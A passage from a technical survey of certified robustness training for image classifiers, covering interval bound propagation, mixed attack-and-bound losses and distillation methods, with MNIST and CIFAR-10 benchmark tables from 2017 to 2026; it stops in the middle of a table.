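Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and slowly lowers κ to 0.5 while raising the radius from zero to its target. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase in radius necessary because an untrained network's intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss is of little use for training. They also trained with larger radii than they tested, using 0.2 for the test at 0.1 and 0.4 for the test at 0.3.

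Gowal and colleagues reached 98.94% clean and 97.77% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.1, and 98.34% and 91.95% at 0.3. At 0.3, their clean accuracy was 13 points higher and their certified accuracy 35 points higher than Wong and colleagues had published. Some of the certified gain came from better verification. When Gowal and colleagues trained a model with Wong and colleagues' method and checked it with an exact solver, it reached 86.48% clean and 73.08% certified accuracy.

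IBP was also much faster than the method of Wong and colleagues. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with their method, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training.

A crude bound can give good certificates because training changes the network in ways that make the bound tighter. On the network for radius 0.3, interval bounds alone certified 91.79% of the test images. An exact solver, given up to ten minutes per image, certified only 16 more of the 10,000 images.

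### CROWN-IBP and faster training

Training on a bound fits the network to that particular bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and then checked it at radius 0.3 with three bounding methods. IBP certified 89.32% of the images. CROWN, a linear method that is usually far tighter, certified 34.74%, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation certified only 2.23%.

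CROWN works backwards from the output. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines, then substitutes these lines layer by layer until a linear function of the pixels bounds the margin. In the example above, x2 would cancel during the substitution and the bound would be exact. The full method repeats this process for every unit in every layer, which is too slow for training large networks.

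Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP computes bounds for the hidden layers with a forward interval pass and does backward substitution only once, for the final margins. With ten classes, the backward part takes about ten times as long as an ordinary forward pass. On MNIST, training starts with the CROWN-IBP margins and gradually shifts to pure interval margins, so the tighter bound mainly stabilizes early training.

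CROWN-IBP reached 98.18% clean and 92.98% certified accuracy at 0.3. At 0.1, later comparisons usually use its results from the setting with the highest certified accuracy, 98.83% clean and 97.76% certified. Another setting in the same experiment gave 0.22 points more clean accuracy (99.05%) and 0.14 points less certified accuracy (97.62%).

Including the clean term in the loss can improve both clean and certified accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained plain IBP without it, they got 96.55% clean and 90.24% certified accuracy at 0.3. Keeping it at half weight raised these to 97.88% and 91.53%. They attribute part of the difference to stability, since pure IBP training often diverges.

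Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the instability to two causes. One is the starting weights. In a layer where each unit has n inputs, the average interval width at the start of training grows by a factor of

(n/2) × average |weight|.

With Xavier initialization, a common way to choose starting weights, the factor is √n/4, or about 45 for the largest layer in Shi and colleagues' experiments, where n = 32,768. Long training schedules had slowly corrected this. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

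The other cause is dead units. A ReLU whose upper input limit is below zero always outputs zero, so its output interval has no width. Training on interval bounds therefore favours switching units off, but a unit that never responds contributes nothing to classification. Shi and colleagues counter this by applying batch normalization to every layer. This standard step rescales a layer's values across a batch of images. It centres the intervals near zero, so fewer units end up permanently off. They also penalize wide intervals and too many dead units early in training, while the radius is still rising.

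These changes cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 20 to 60. An earlier version of CROWN-IBP needed 2,000 passes through CIFAR-10, whereas Shi and colleagues used 160. Later interval-based methods used the same training procedure.

### Why looser bounds train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five bounds to test whether tighter bounds, which contain less slack to suppress, are also better for training. They measured tightness separately, by how many images each bound could certify on one ordinary network across a range of radii. Higher values mean tighter bounds.

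| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, a hybrid of intervals and linear bounds | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Relaxation of Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that interval training, which uses the loosest bound, gives higher clean and certified accuracy than training with more precise bounds.

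Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one bound is strictly tighter than another, the best network it can certify is at least as good as the best the looser bound can certify. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, yet training with it gave a certified accuracy 3.1 points lower. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find the better networks that hBox could certify.

Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that some bounds make the loss discontinuous, meaning that it can jump when a weight changes by a tiny amount. For example, CROWN bounds an uncertain ReLU from below with the line z ≥ 0 if u is no larger than −ℓ, and z ≥ a otherwise. With ℓ = −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 switches the line, and the lowest output that the line allows drops from 0 to −1. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this jump. hBox and CROWN-IBP also have discontinuities.

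The other reason is sensitivity. Some bounds depend on the weights in such a complicated way that the loss curves sharply even where it is continuous, so the gradient is reliable only for very small steps. This would explain the weak result of Wong and Kolter's relaxation, whose bound is continuous. Interval bounds are continuous and also have low sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, that linear relaxations restrict the network too much. In their experiment, the weights of a network trained with the method of Wong and colleagues stopped growing and then shrank slightly as the radius rose, while those of a CROWN-IBP network kept growing. The two explanations are compatible, since a loss that is hard to optimize may itself produce small weights. The theorem favours the optimization explanation because it rules out tightness itself as the problem.

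Fixing the loss has proved difficult. Jovanović and colleagues modified several bounds and found that improving one property often damaged another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* smooths the loss instead, which makes training with tight bounds workable and supports the view that the shape of the loss was the obstacle. But in *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) still judge intervals the most effective bound for training.

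### MNIST scores from 2017 to 2026

The table lists published results by date. SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP mix attacks with interval bounds, and AD-CERT adds distillation from an adversarially trained teacher. SortNet is a specialized 1-Lipschitz network.

| Year | Method | Scores from | Clean, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Clean, 0.3 | Certified, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Convex relaxation | Wong and Kolter | 98.20% | 94.18% | none | none |
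| 2018 | Convex relaxation, scaled up | Gowal and colleagues | 98.92% | 96.33% | 85.13% | 56.90% |
| 2018 | IBP | Gowal and colleagues | 98.94% | 97.77% | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | Zhang and colleagues | 98.83% | 97.76% | 98.18% | 92.98% |
| 2021 | IBP, short schedule | Mao and colleagues | 98.84% | 97.95% | 97.67% | 93.10% |
| 2022 | SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 99.01% | 98.14% | 98.46% | 93.40% |
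| 2023 | SABR | Mao and colleagues | 99.23% | 98.22% | 98.75% | 93.40% |
| 2023 | TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 99.19% | 98.39% | 97.94% | 93.62% |
| 2023 | STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 99.15% | 98.37% | 98.53% | 93.51% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 99.25% | 98.38% | 98.80% | 93.62% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.85% | 93.98% |

Mao and colleagues also report that an undefended CNN-7 reaches 99.50% clean accuracy on MNIST, which serves as a baseline. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 0.25 points lower at radius 0.1 and 0.65 points lower at radius 0.3, or 25 and 65 extra mistakes on 10,000 digits.

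At a perturbation radius of 0.3, almost all of the improvement came within 2018. The loss in clean accuracy was 14.37 points for the scaled-up convex relaxation and 1.16 for the first IBP network, and it has since shrunk by only half a point. At a radius of 0.1, the accuracy loss fell from 1.30 points in 2017 to 0.56 in 2018 and 0.25 in 2024, where it has stayed. Architecture accounts for some of these differences, since the earliest networks were smaller than CNN-7.

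Clean accuracy at 0.3 fell for three years after the first IBP result, from 98.34% to 98.18% and then 97.67%, while certified accuracy rose from 91.95% to 93.10%. Progress therefore looks larger when measured from 2021. AD-CERT has 1.18 points more clean accuracy than the 2021 IBP network, but only 0.51 points more than the one from 2018.

Much of the later recovery did not require a new method. Mao and colleagues retrained six methods with a common code base and more careful settings:

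| Method, retuned in 2025 | Clean, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Clean, 0.3 | Certified, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% | 98.21% | 98.48% | 93.90% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.40% | 98.66% | 93.68% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| STAPS | 99.11% | 98.47% | 98.74% | 93.64% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% | 98.74% | 93.90% |

In the published results at a perturbation radius of 0.3, MTL-IBP led the 2021 version of IBP by 1.13 points in clean accuracy and 0.52 points in certified accuracy. After retuning, those leads shrank to 0.20 and 0.10 points. The newer methods keep a clearer advantage in clean accuracy at a radius of 0.1, where MTL-IBP leads IBP by 0.31 points.

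In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the settings of four methods at radius 0.3. Plain IBP reached 98.52% clean and 94.00% certified accuracy, the highest certified figure in the series, even though they gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image. This result accounts for 0.85 of the 1.18 points of clean accuracy gained since 2021. The search also found a SABR network with 98.77% clean and 93.43% certified accuracy, and an MTL-IBP network with 98.66% and 93.73%. Because the methods scored so similarly, they conclude that this benchmark has probably reached a performance barrier and advise caution about small reported gains.

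AD-CERT, which was not part of the search, is a mild counterexample. It certifies two fewer images than the tuned IBP network but labels 33 more correctly, and it beats the SABR and MTL-IBP networks on both measures. However, Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as ties because repeated training runs vary by about that much, so by their standard AD-CERT and tuned IBP are tied.

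At radius 0.1, the AD-CERT network has 98.55% accuracy under AutoAttack and 98.53% certified accuracy, so only two test images are undecided. At 0.3 the figures are 94.64% and 93.98%, which leaves 66 undecided. A better verifier could therefore raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and any further gain would require a different network.

Such a network may exist. The methods that converged near 94% all train the same architecture with interval bounds, so their agreement is evidence of a limit on that combination rather than on MNIST. The best adversarially trained CNN-7 in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues has 99.51% clean accuracy and 95.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.3. Its robustness is not certified, and a stronger attack might lower the second figure, but nothing yet rules out a network with about one point more certified accuracy and no loss of clean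 accuracy.

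## CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255: mixing attacks with bounds

Training on interval bounds alone worked well on MNIST, where the certified networks were about a point lower in clean accuracy than an undefended one, but it worked badly on CIFAR-10. According to Mao and colleagues, an undefended CNN-7 reaches 91.27% clean accuracy there, slightly above the minimum of 89.89% inferred earlier from a distillation experiment. The IBP network that Shi and colleagues trained for radius 2/255 in 2021 reached only 66.84% clean accuracy, 24.4 points below the undefended network, with 52.85% certified accuracy.

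Earlier bound-based methods were slightly more accurate on clean images. In 2018, the scaled-up convex relaxation of Wong and colleagues reached 68.3% clean and 53.9% certified accuracy, and the first IBP networks reached 70.2% and 50.0%. CROWN-IBP reached 71.52% and 53.97% in 2019.

All of these methods train for robustness using only a bound. Tightening the bound lowers clean accuracy, and some of this tightening is unnecessary if a stronger verifier, such as branch-and-bound, is used after training. The interval bounds then only have to be tight enough for the branch-and-bound search to finish in time, so the network can keep more of the features that help it classify.

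The methods that followed therefore train on a loss that lies between the loss under an attack and the loss computed from bounds. This loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not guarantee robustness. The certificates are still valid because the verifier checks the trained network without using the training loss.

### COLT: attacks inside the verifier's approximation

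*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) was the first paper in this series to combine an attack with a verifier during training. Its method, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), computes a region that contains every value a hidden layer can take as the image changes within the radius. An attack then searches this region for the point where the network's loss is highest, and training lowers the loss there.

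The region also contains points that no allowed image can produce. In the earlier example, a layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, where each input can vary by up to ε. Intervals allow y1 and y2 to both equal 2ε, but this would require x1 = 2ε, which is outside the radius. An attack on the hidden layer could still choose this impossible point. Training against such points makes the network robust to the verifier's overestimates as well as to real perturbations.

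COLT uses zonotopes instead of intervals. A zonotope describes each unit as a linear expression in a set of shared variables, so it captures how units vary together and would exclude the impossible point in the example. The zonotope still overestimates the output of any ReLU whose input can change sign. COLT works through the network layer by layer, freezing the layers before the region it attacks and training those after that region.

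*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), which presents a competing method called AdvIBP, reports that attacks on a hidden layer in this scheme succeed easily when the region is loose. The points they find also lie far from the region's boundary, so lowering the loss there does not necessarily tighten the region. COLT limits the size of the region with separate penalties, whereas AdvIBP puts the loss computed from the bounds directly into training. Most later methods also include that loss.

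COLT reached 78.4% clean and 60.5% certified accuracy. Balunović and Vechev compare this with 71.5% and 54.0% for CROWN-IBP, the best method published at about the same time. Both accuracies rose by more than six points at the same radius, so COLT made real progress rather than trading one for the other. In an earlier version of their abstract, Balunović and Vechev reported 78.8% clean and 58.1% certified accuracy. They warn in the instructions for their code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

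### IBP-R: a penalty on uncertain ReLUs

IBP-R, from 2022, matched COLT's performance at small radii with a much simpler procedure. It trains on attacked images in the ordinary way and adds a penalty for every ReLU whose input can change sign. As De Palma describes it, the penalty comes from the interval limits ℓ and u on each ReLU's input:

loss = attack loss + λ × sum of u × |ℓ| over all ReLUs with ℓ < 0 < u.

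The product u × |ℓ| is twice the area of the triangle that encloses an uncertain ReLU in Wong and Kolter's relaxation. A unit with limits −1 and 1 adds 1 to the sum. A unit with limits −0.1 and 1.9 has an equally wide interval but adds only 0.19, because its input is nearly always positive. Training with this penalty pushes units to be always on or always off, which leaves fewer cases for branch-and-bound to split.

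The weight λ can be very small; De Palma used 0.0002 at this radius. The highest scores De Palma lists for IBP-R, which come from a later evaluation, are 80.46% clean and 62.03% certified accuracy.

### SABR: bounds on a small box

SABR, published in 2023, keeps interval propagation but applies it to only a small part of the allowed region. It first runs projected gradient descent to find a damaging perturbation, then places a small box around the attacked image:

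box radius = λε, with the centre moved to within (1 − λ)ε of the original image.

Moving the centre keeps the whole box inside the allowed region. Suppose a pixel value is 100/255, the radius is 2/255 and λ is 0.01. If the attack raises the value to 102/255, SABR moves the centre back to 101.98/255 and propagates the interval from 101.96/255 to 102/255. Plain IBP would propagate the interval from 98/255 to 102/255, which is a hundred times as wide.

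Interval widths grow in proportion to the input width until they reach a ReLU. The small box starts with a hundredth of the width, so far fewer ReLUs have intervals that include zero, and the penalty for slack is correspondingly weaker. But the loss leaves out almost all of the allowed region and depends on the attack having found the right part of it.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR weakens the bound further by shrinking the intervals towards zero by a fixed factor at every ReLU. Its published scores are 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for the 2021 IBP network.

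### TAPS and STAPS: bounds first, then an attack

TAPS, also from 2023, divides the network into two parts. Interval propagation through the first part gives a box of possible values at the dividing layer, and an attack then searches this box for the values that make the second part do worst. The interval step overestimates the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS resembles COLT in attacking a hidden layer. De Palma describes the difference as a link between the gradients, because in TAPS the attack's gradient flows back into the interval bounds, so the first part of the network also learns to make the box less harmful.

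TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, which makes training slow. Melis and colleagues give the cost of one training step as

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t),

where T is the cost of an ordinary training step, t is the share of T spent on the first part, K is the number of classes and M is the number of attack steps. With ten classes, eight attack steps and a network divided halfway, this comes to 46T. SABR would need 10T with the same number of attack steps.

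STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full region, which raised clean accuracy from 75.09% to 79.76% and certified accuracy from 61.56% to 62.98%. Starting from the full region evidently still constrained the first part of the network too much.

### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP: a weighted average

In 2024, De Palma and other researchers showed that a weighted average is enough. They called a training loss expressive if a single setting, α, can move it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the bound loss at α = 1, always rising and never leaving the range between them. SABR has this property if its box grows with α. The simplest loss that has it is MTL-IBP:

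L = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × bound loss.

The closely related CC-IBP averages the margins before it computes the loss:

margin = (1 − α) × margin under attack + α × lower bound on the margin.

The difference appears even with two classes, where the cross-entropy loss for a margin m is log(1 + e^−m). Suppose the margin under attack is 2, the interval bound on it is −100, and α is 0.01.

| Loss | Calculation | Result |
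|---|---|---|
| Attack only | log(1 + e^−2) | 0.13 |
| Bound only | log(1 + e^100) | 100 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.99 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 100 | 1.13 |
| CC-IBP | margin 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98, then log(1 + e^−0.98) | 0.32 |

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, so the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as the CC-IBP loss at the same α. Values of α are therefore not directly comparable between the two methods. At this radius, De Palma uses 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP.

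Both methods also run their attacks over a larger region than the one they certify, with De Palma's attacks extending to 2.1 times the radius. Kaulen and colleagues compare the effect to that of SABR's shrunken intervals, which also shift the balance towards the attack.

The two methods have almost identical published scores. MTL-IBP has 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, and CC-IBP has 80.09% and 63.78%. Despite their different mechanisms, SABR, STAPS, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP all lie within one point of each other on both measures. They all use a bound term with little influence on the loss, and this seems to matter more than how each method builds that term.

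### What a small α does

Even at a weight of 0.004, the bound term can dominate the loss early in training, because interval bounds can be very loose before training tightens them. A bound loss of 1,000, for example, would add 4 to the total, more than the loss of 2.3 from random guessing among ten classes. The attack term has more influence once the intervals are tighter.

Lowering α raises clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rises at first, then collapses. Melis and colleagues found this pattern on TinyImageNet, where they tested their own mixed loss with eight values of α between 0.05 and 0.0005. They note that earlier papers had found the same for other methods.

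Certified accuracy rises at first because only correctly classified images can be certified. A strong bound term makes the network misclassify many images. Weakening it corrects some of these mistakes, and branch-and-bound can still certify many of the corrected images. Below a certain α, the search runs out of time, as it does on adversarially trained networks. Clean accuracy keeps rising as α falls, so the most accurate networks in this family cannot be verified.

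Melis and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks without the bound term (α = 0). Their distillation method then reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 73.62% under AutoAttack, compared with 79.21% and 68.39% when the bound term had 1% of the weight (α = 0.01). Adding the term therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 9.4 points and accuracy under attack by about 5.2 points, but raised the share of test images that could be certified from almost none to 65%. Small differences in training between the two experiments may affect the exact figures.

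Weaker bounds also leave more images undecided. In the retuned networks of Mao and colleagues, 56.10% of images survive the strongest attacks and the verifier's own search for counterexamples under plain IBP, and the verifier certifies 55.99%. For MTL-IBP the figures are 67.69% and 64.41%, which leaves 3.3% of images undecided, compared with 0.1% for plain IBP. A faster verifier would therefore help networks trained with mixed losses but hardly affect those trained on intervals alone.

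Verification can take longer than training. De Palma needed 4.4 hours to train a CC-IBP network at this radius, and estimates about 20 hours to verify it on the full test set.

### CC-Dist: matching a robust teacher's features

De Palma used CC-Dist (2026) to train the certified students described earlier, each with an adversarially trained CNN-7 as its teacher. The student's loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between its features and the teacher's. These features are the 512 values that enter the last linear layer.

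For each feature, CC-Dist takes the student's value under attack and its lower and upper interval limits, and mixes them with the same α as the CC-IBP loss:

low = (1 − α) × value under attack + α × lower limit,

high = (1 − α) × value under attack + α × upper limit.

The penalty for the feature is the larger of the squared distances from these two points to the teacher's value on the unmodified image. For example, if a feature is 1 under attack, its limits are 0 and 11, α is 0.01 and the teacher's value is 1.5, then low is 0.99, high is 1.10 and the penalty is (1.5 − 0.99)² ≈ 0.26. CC-Dist sums the penalties over all features and multiplies the sum by 5/512, which gives five times the average penalty.

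The penalty compares only the student's features under attack with the teacher's clean features when α = 0, and covers the worst value the intervals allow when α = 1. De Palma proves that passing the mixed features through the last linear layer gives exactly the mixed margins of CC-IBP, so the two parts of the loss act on the same quantities.

De Palma trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP with the same code, but left out the teacher's penalty for the CC-IBP runs. Each method was trained six times, whereas most earlier papers had compared single runs. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

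| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83% ± 0.29 | 69.03% ± 0.31 | 63.51% ± 0.25 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% ± 0.15 | 70.62% ± 0.17 | 64.43% ± 0.24 |

The gains are 1.8 points in clean accuracy, 1.6 under attack and 0.9 in certified accuracy, and none of the intervals overlap. Both methods used the α that an earlier paper had chosen for CC-IBP, so a better choice of α does not explain the difference. But De Palma chose the teacher by how well its student performed, which gave CC-Dist an extra setting to tune.

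The teacher also helped other methods. De Palma adapted the penalty to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, and trained each four times with and without it.

| Method | Clean without teacher | Clean with teacher | Certified without teacher | Certified with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.38% | 81.22% | 63.54% | 64.33% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 81.69% | 63.21% | 64.09% |
| IBP-R | 79.55% | 80.96% | 60.84% | 61.74% |

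Clean accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.8 points in every case, clearly more than the variation between runs. Certified accuracy rose by just under a point, but only MTL-IBP's gain was large enough that the confidence intervals did not overlap.

The teacher's robustness matters for the student's certified accuracy but not for its clean accuracy. When De Palma replaced the adversarially trained teacher with an undefended one, the student's clean accuracy barely changed (81.48%, compared with 81.55% for the first CC-Dist run), but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, about a point below CC-IBP with no teacher. An undefended teacher can therefore pass on better features for clean images, but the student apparently cannot keep some of them stable under perturbation.

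Matching the teacher's output scores instead of its features gave 80.61% clean and 63.65% certified accuracy, and matching an earlier layer gave 80.84% and 63.11%. Applying a plain penalty to the student's features on unmodified images gave 81.52% and 64.50%, almost the same as the full method. Mixing intervals into the penalty therefore contributes little at this radius, as one would expect with α at 0.01.

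De Palma also tried a larger network, PreActResNet18, for both teacher and student. Distillation raised its clean accuracy from 73.40% to 74.01% and its certified accuracy from 52.88% to 53.63%. The certified figures come from CROWN alone, because the branch-and-bound program did not support the network, so they aren't comparable with those for CNN-7. The clean figures are comparable, and are below CNN-7's averages by 6.4 points for CC-IBP and 7.6 points for CC-Dist. When the loss includes interval bounds, a larger network doesn't automatically improve accuracy the way it does in ordinary training.

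De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist network takes about 30 hours, about 1.5 times as long as verifying a CC-IBP network. Training the teacher adds only about 37 minutes.

### AD-CERT: matching a robust teacher's probabilities

Melis and colleagues also use an adversarially trained teacher but leave the bound term as it is. Their method, AD-CERT, changes only the attack term of MTL-IBP:

L = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α × bound loss.

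The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Training moves the student's probabilities for an attacked image toward the teacher's probabilities for the unmodified image.

Melis and colleagues prove that, for a fixed attacked image, the new term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. For each class, the gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Ordinary labels give the correct class a probability of 100%, which a network can approach only by making its margins ever larger. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 8%, the loss is lowest when the margin between the two is log(0.90/0.08), or about 2.4. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with a bound.

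AD-CERT does not meet the formal definition of an expressive loss, because its attack term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It still performs well, which is evidence that the definition describes a useful family of methods but is not a requirement for good performance.

AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, the highest certified figure in the series. Its certified accuracy is 0.5 points higher than that of CC-Dist, but its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower and also slightly below that of MTL-IBP in 2024. AD-CERT therefore improves certified accuracy at this radius without reducing the loss of clean accuracy.

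The certified lead is also uncertain. Melis and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds only at radius 8/255. They also give 65.20% in the same paper for the same settings at 2/255, a small difference but a quarter of the lead over CC-Dist. When they reran CC-Dist, they got a much lower certified accuracy than De Palma reports, a disagreement that depends on details of training and verification.

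Without the bound term, matching the teacher's features again gave higher clean accuracy than matching its probabilities, 89.52% compared with 88.64%. The teacher's own clean accuracy was 88.67%. Under AutoAttack, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other, so features seem to carry more of the information that helps on clean images. Melis and colleagues also added a second term to AD-CERT that matches the teacher's probabilities on clean images. This raised clean accuracy to 79.87% but lowered certified accuracy to 64.36%.

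### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The last column shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each method loses relative to the undefended CNN-7, which reaches 91.27%. The earliest methods used different networks, which explains part of their loss.

| Year | Method | Scores from | Clean | Certified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Convex relaxation, scaled up | Balunović and Vechev | 68.3% | 53.9% | 23.0 |
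| 2018 | IBP | Gowal and colleagues | 70.2% | 50.0% | 21.1 |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 71.52% | 53.97% | 19.8 |
| 2020 | COLT | Balunović and Vechev | 78.4% | 60.5% | 12.9 |
| 2021 | IBP, short schedule | Mao and colleagues | 66.84% | 52.85% | 24.4 |
| 2022 | SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% | 56.94% | 23.6 |
| 2022 | IBP-R, evaluated later | De Palma | 80.46% | 62.03% | 10.8 |
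| 2023 | SABR | Mao and colleagues | 79.24% | 62.84% | 12.0 |
| 2023 | TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 75.09% | 61.56% | 16.2 |
| 2023 | STAPS | Mao and colleagues | 79.76% | 62.98% | 11.5 |
| 2024 | CC-IBP | De Palma | 80.09% | 63.78% | 11.2 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 80.11% | 63.24% | 11.2 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55% | 64.60% | 9.7 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 12.1 |
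| 2026 | SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% | 9.3 |

The largest single advance came in 2020, when COLT raised clean accuracy by 6.9 points over CROWN-IBP and certified accuracy by 6.5. Over the following six years, clean accuracy rose by another 3.6 points and certified accuracy by 4.6. As on MNIST, the low IBP score of 2021 makes later progress look larger than it was. SABR's clean accuracy was 12.4 points higher than that IBP network's but less than a point higher than COLT's.

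The improvement from CC-IBP to CC-Dist is large by recent standards. De Palma calculates that SABR improved on the best earlier method by 1.05 points of clean accuracy and 0.87 points of certified accuracy, STAPS by 0.52 and 0.14, and CC-IBP by 0.20 and 0.50. CC-Dist's average gains were 1.76 and 0.92.

Retuning has changed the scores of several methods by similar amounts. The next table compares published scores with those from Mao and colleagues' 2025 grid search and Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 automated search. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues report two networks per method. The table shows the one with higher clean accuracy, except for MTL-IBP, where the two have almost the same clean accuracy and the table shows the one with higher certified accuracy.

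| Method | Published | Retuned, 2025 | Retuned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 71.40%, 55.54% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.78%, 59.86% |
| TAPS | 75.09%, 61.56% | 74.44%, 61.27% | not tested |
| STAPS | 79.76%, 62.98% | 77.05%, 64.21% | not tested |
| SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 81.96%, 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |

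Careful tuning nearly erased the advantage of mixing attacks with bounds on MNIST, but much of it remains on CIFAR-10 at this radius. In the 2026 search, SABR leads IBP by 10.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.6 points of certified accuracy. It leads CROWN-IBP, which uses no attacks, by 5.2 and 4.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 8.9 in the published scores. With current tuning and verification, CROWN-IBP comes within two points of COLT's 2020 result on both measures, so part of COLT's original lead probably came from competitors that had been tuned too little.

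The retuned SABR network has 0.4 points more clean accuracy than CC-Dist and 0.5 points less certified accuracy, differences that Kaulen and colleagues would count as a tie. A better search over the settings of a 2023 method recovered about as much clean accuracy as a robust teacher did. Combining the two might recover more, because De Palma's teacher improved every method it was tried on at this radius, but neither paper tests distillation on a network tuned this thoroughly.

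## CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255: little progress since 2018

Certifiably robust networks lose far more clean accuracy at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255. The best networks for the smaller radius label about 82% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, comparable ReLU networks reach about 55%, which is about 36 points below the undefended CNN-7's 91.27%. Verifiers can certify fewer than 36% of the test images at this radius.

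Most of this loss comes from requiring a proof of robustness. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 for this radius has 78.16% clean accuracy, 13.1 points below the undefended network. The certified student trained from it has 55.13%, another 23.0 points lower. At 2/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and certified training lowered it by another 6.7.

### ReLU networks from 2020 to 2026

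Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since interval training began in 2018. The table lists published scores from 2020 on. Its last column gives the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points, relative to the undefended CNN-7.

| Year | Method | Scores from | Clean | Certified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 46.29% | 33.38% | 45.0 |
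| 2021 | IBP, short schedule | De Palma | 48.94% | 34.97% | 42.3 |
| 2022 | IBP-R | De Palma | 52.74% | 27.55% | 38.5 |
| 2023 | SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 52.38% | 35.13% | 38.9 |
| 2023 | STAPS | De Palma | 52.82% | 34.65% | 38.5 |
| 2024 | CC-IBP | De Palma | 53.71% | 35.27% | 37.6 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 53.35% | 35.44% | 37.9 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.13% | 35.52% | 36.1 |
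| 2026 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% | 37.6 |

From IBP in 2021 to AD-CERT in 2026, certified accuracy rose by 0.87 points, or 87 of the 10,000 test images. Even the order of the recent methods is uncertain, because De Palma's 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's average certified accuracy is half a point either way, wider than the gap between CC-Dist and either AD-CERT or MTL-IBP.

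Clean accuracy improved more, by 6.2 points from IBP to CC-Dist, but better tuning of the 2021 method achieves more than half of that gain. The next table shows results from Mao and colleagues' 2025 grid search and Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 automated search, with clean accuracy first in each cell.

| Method | Retuned, 2025 | Retuned, 2026, higher clean accuracy | Retuned, 2026, higher certified accuracy |
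|---|---|---|---|
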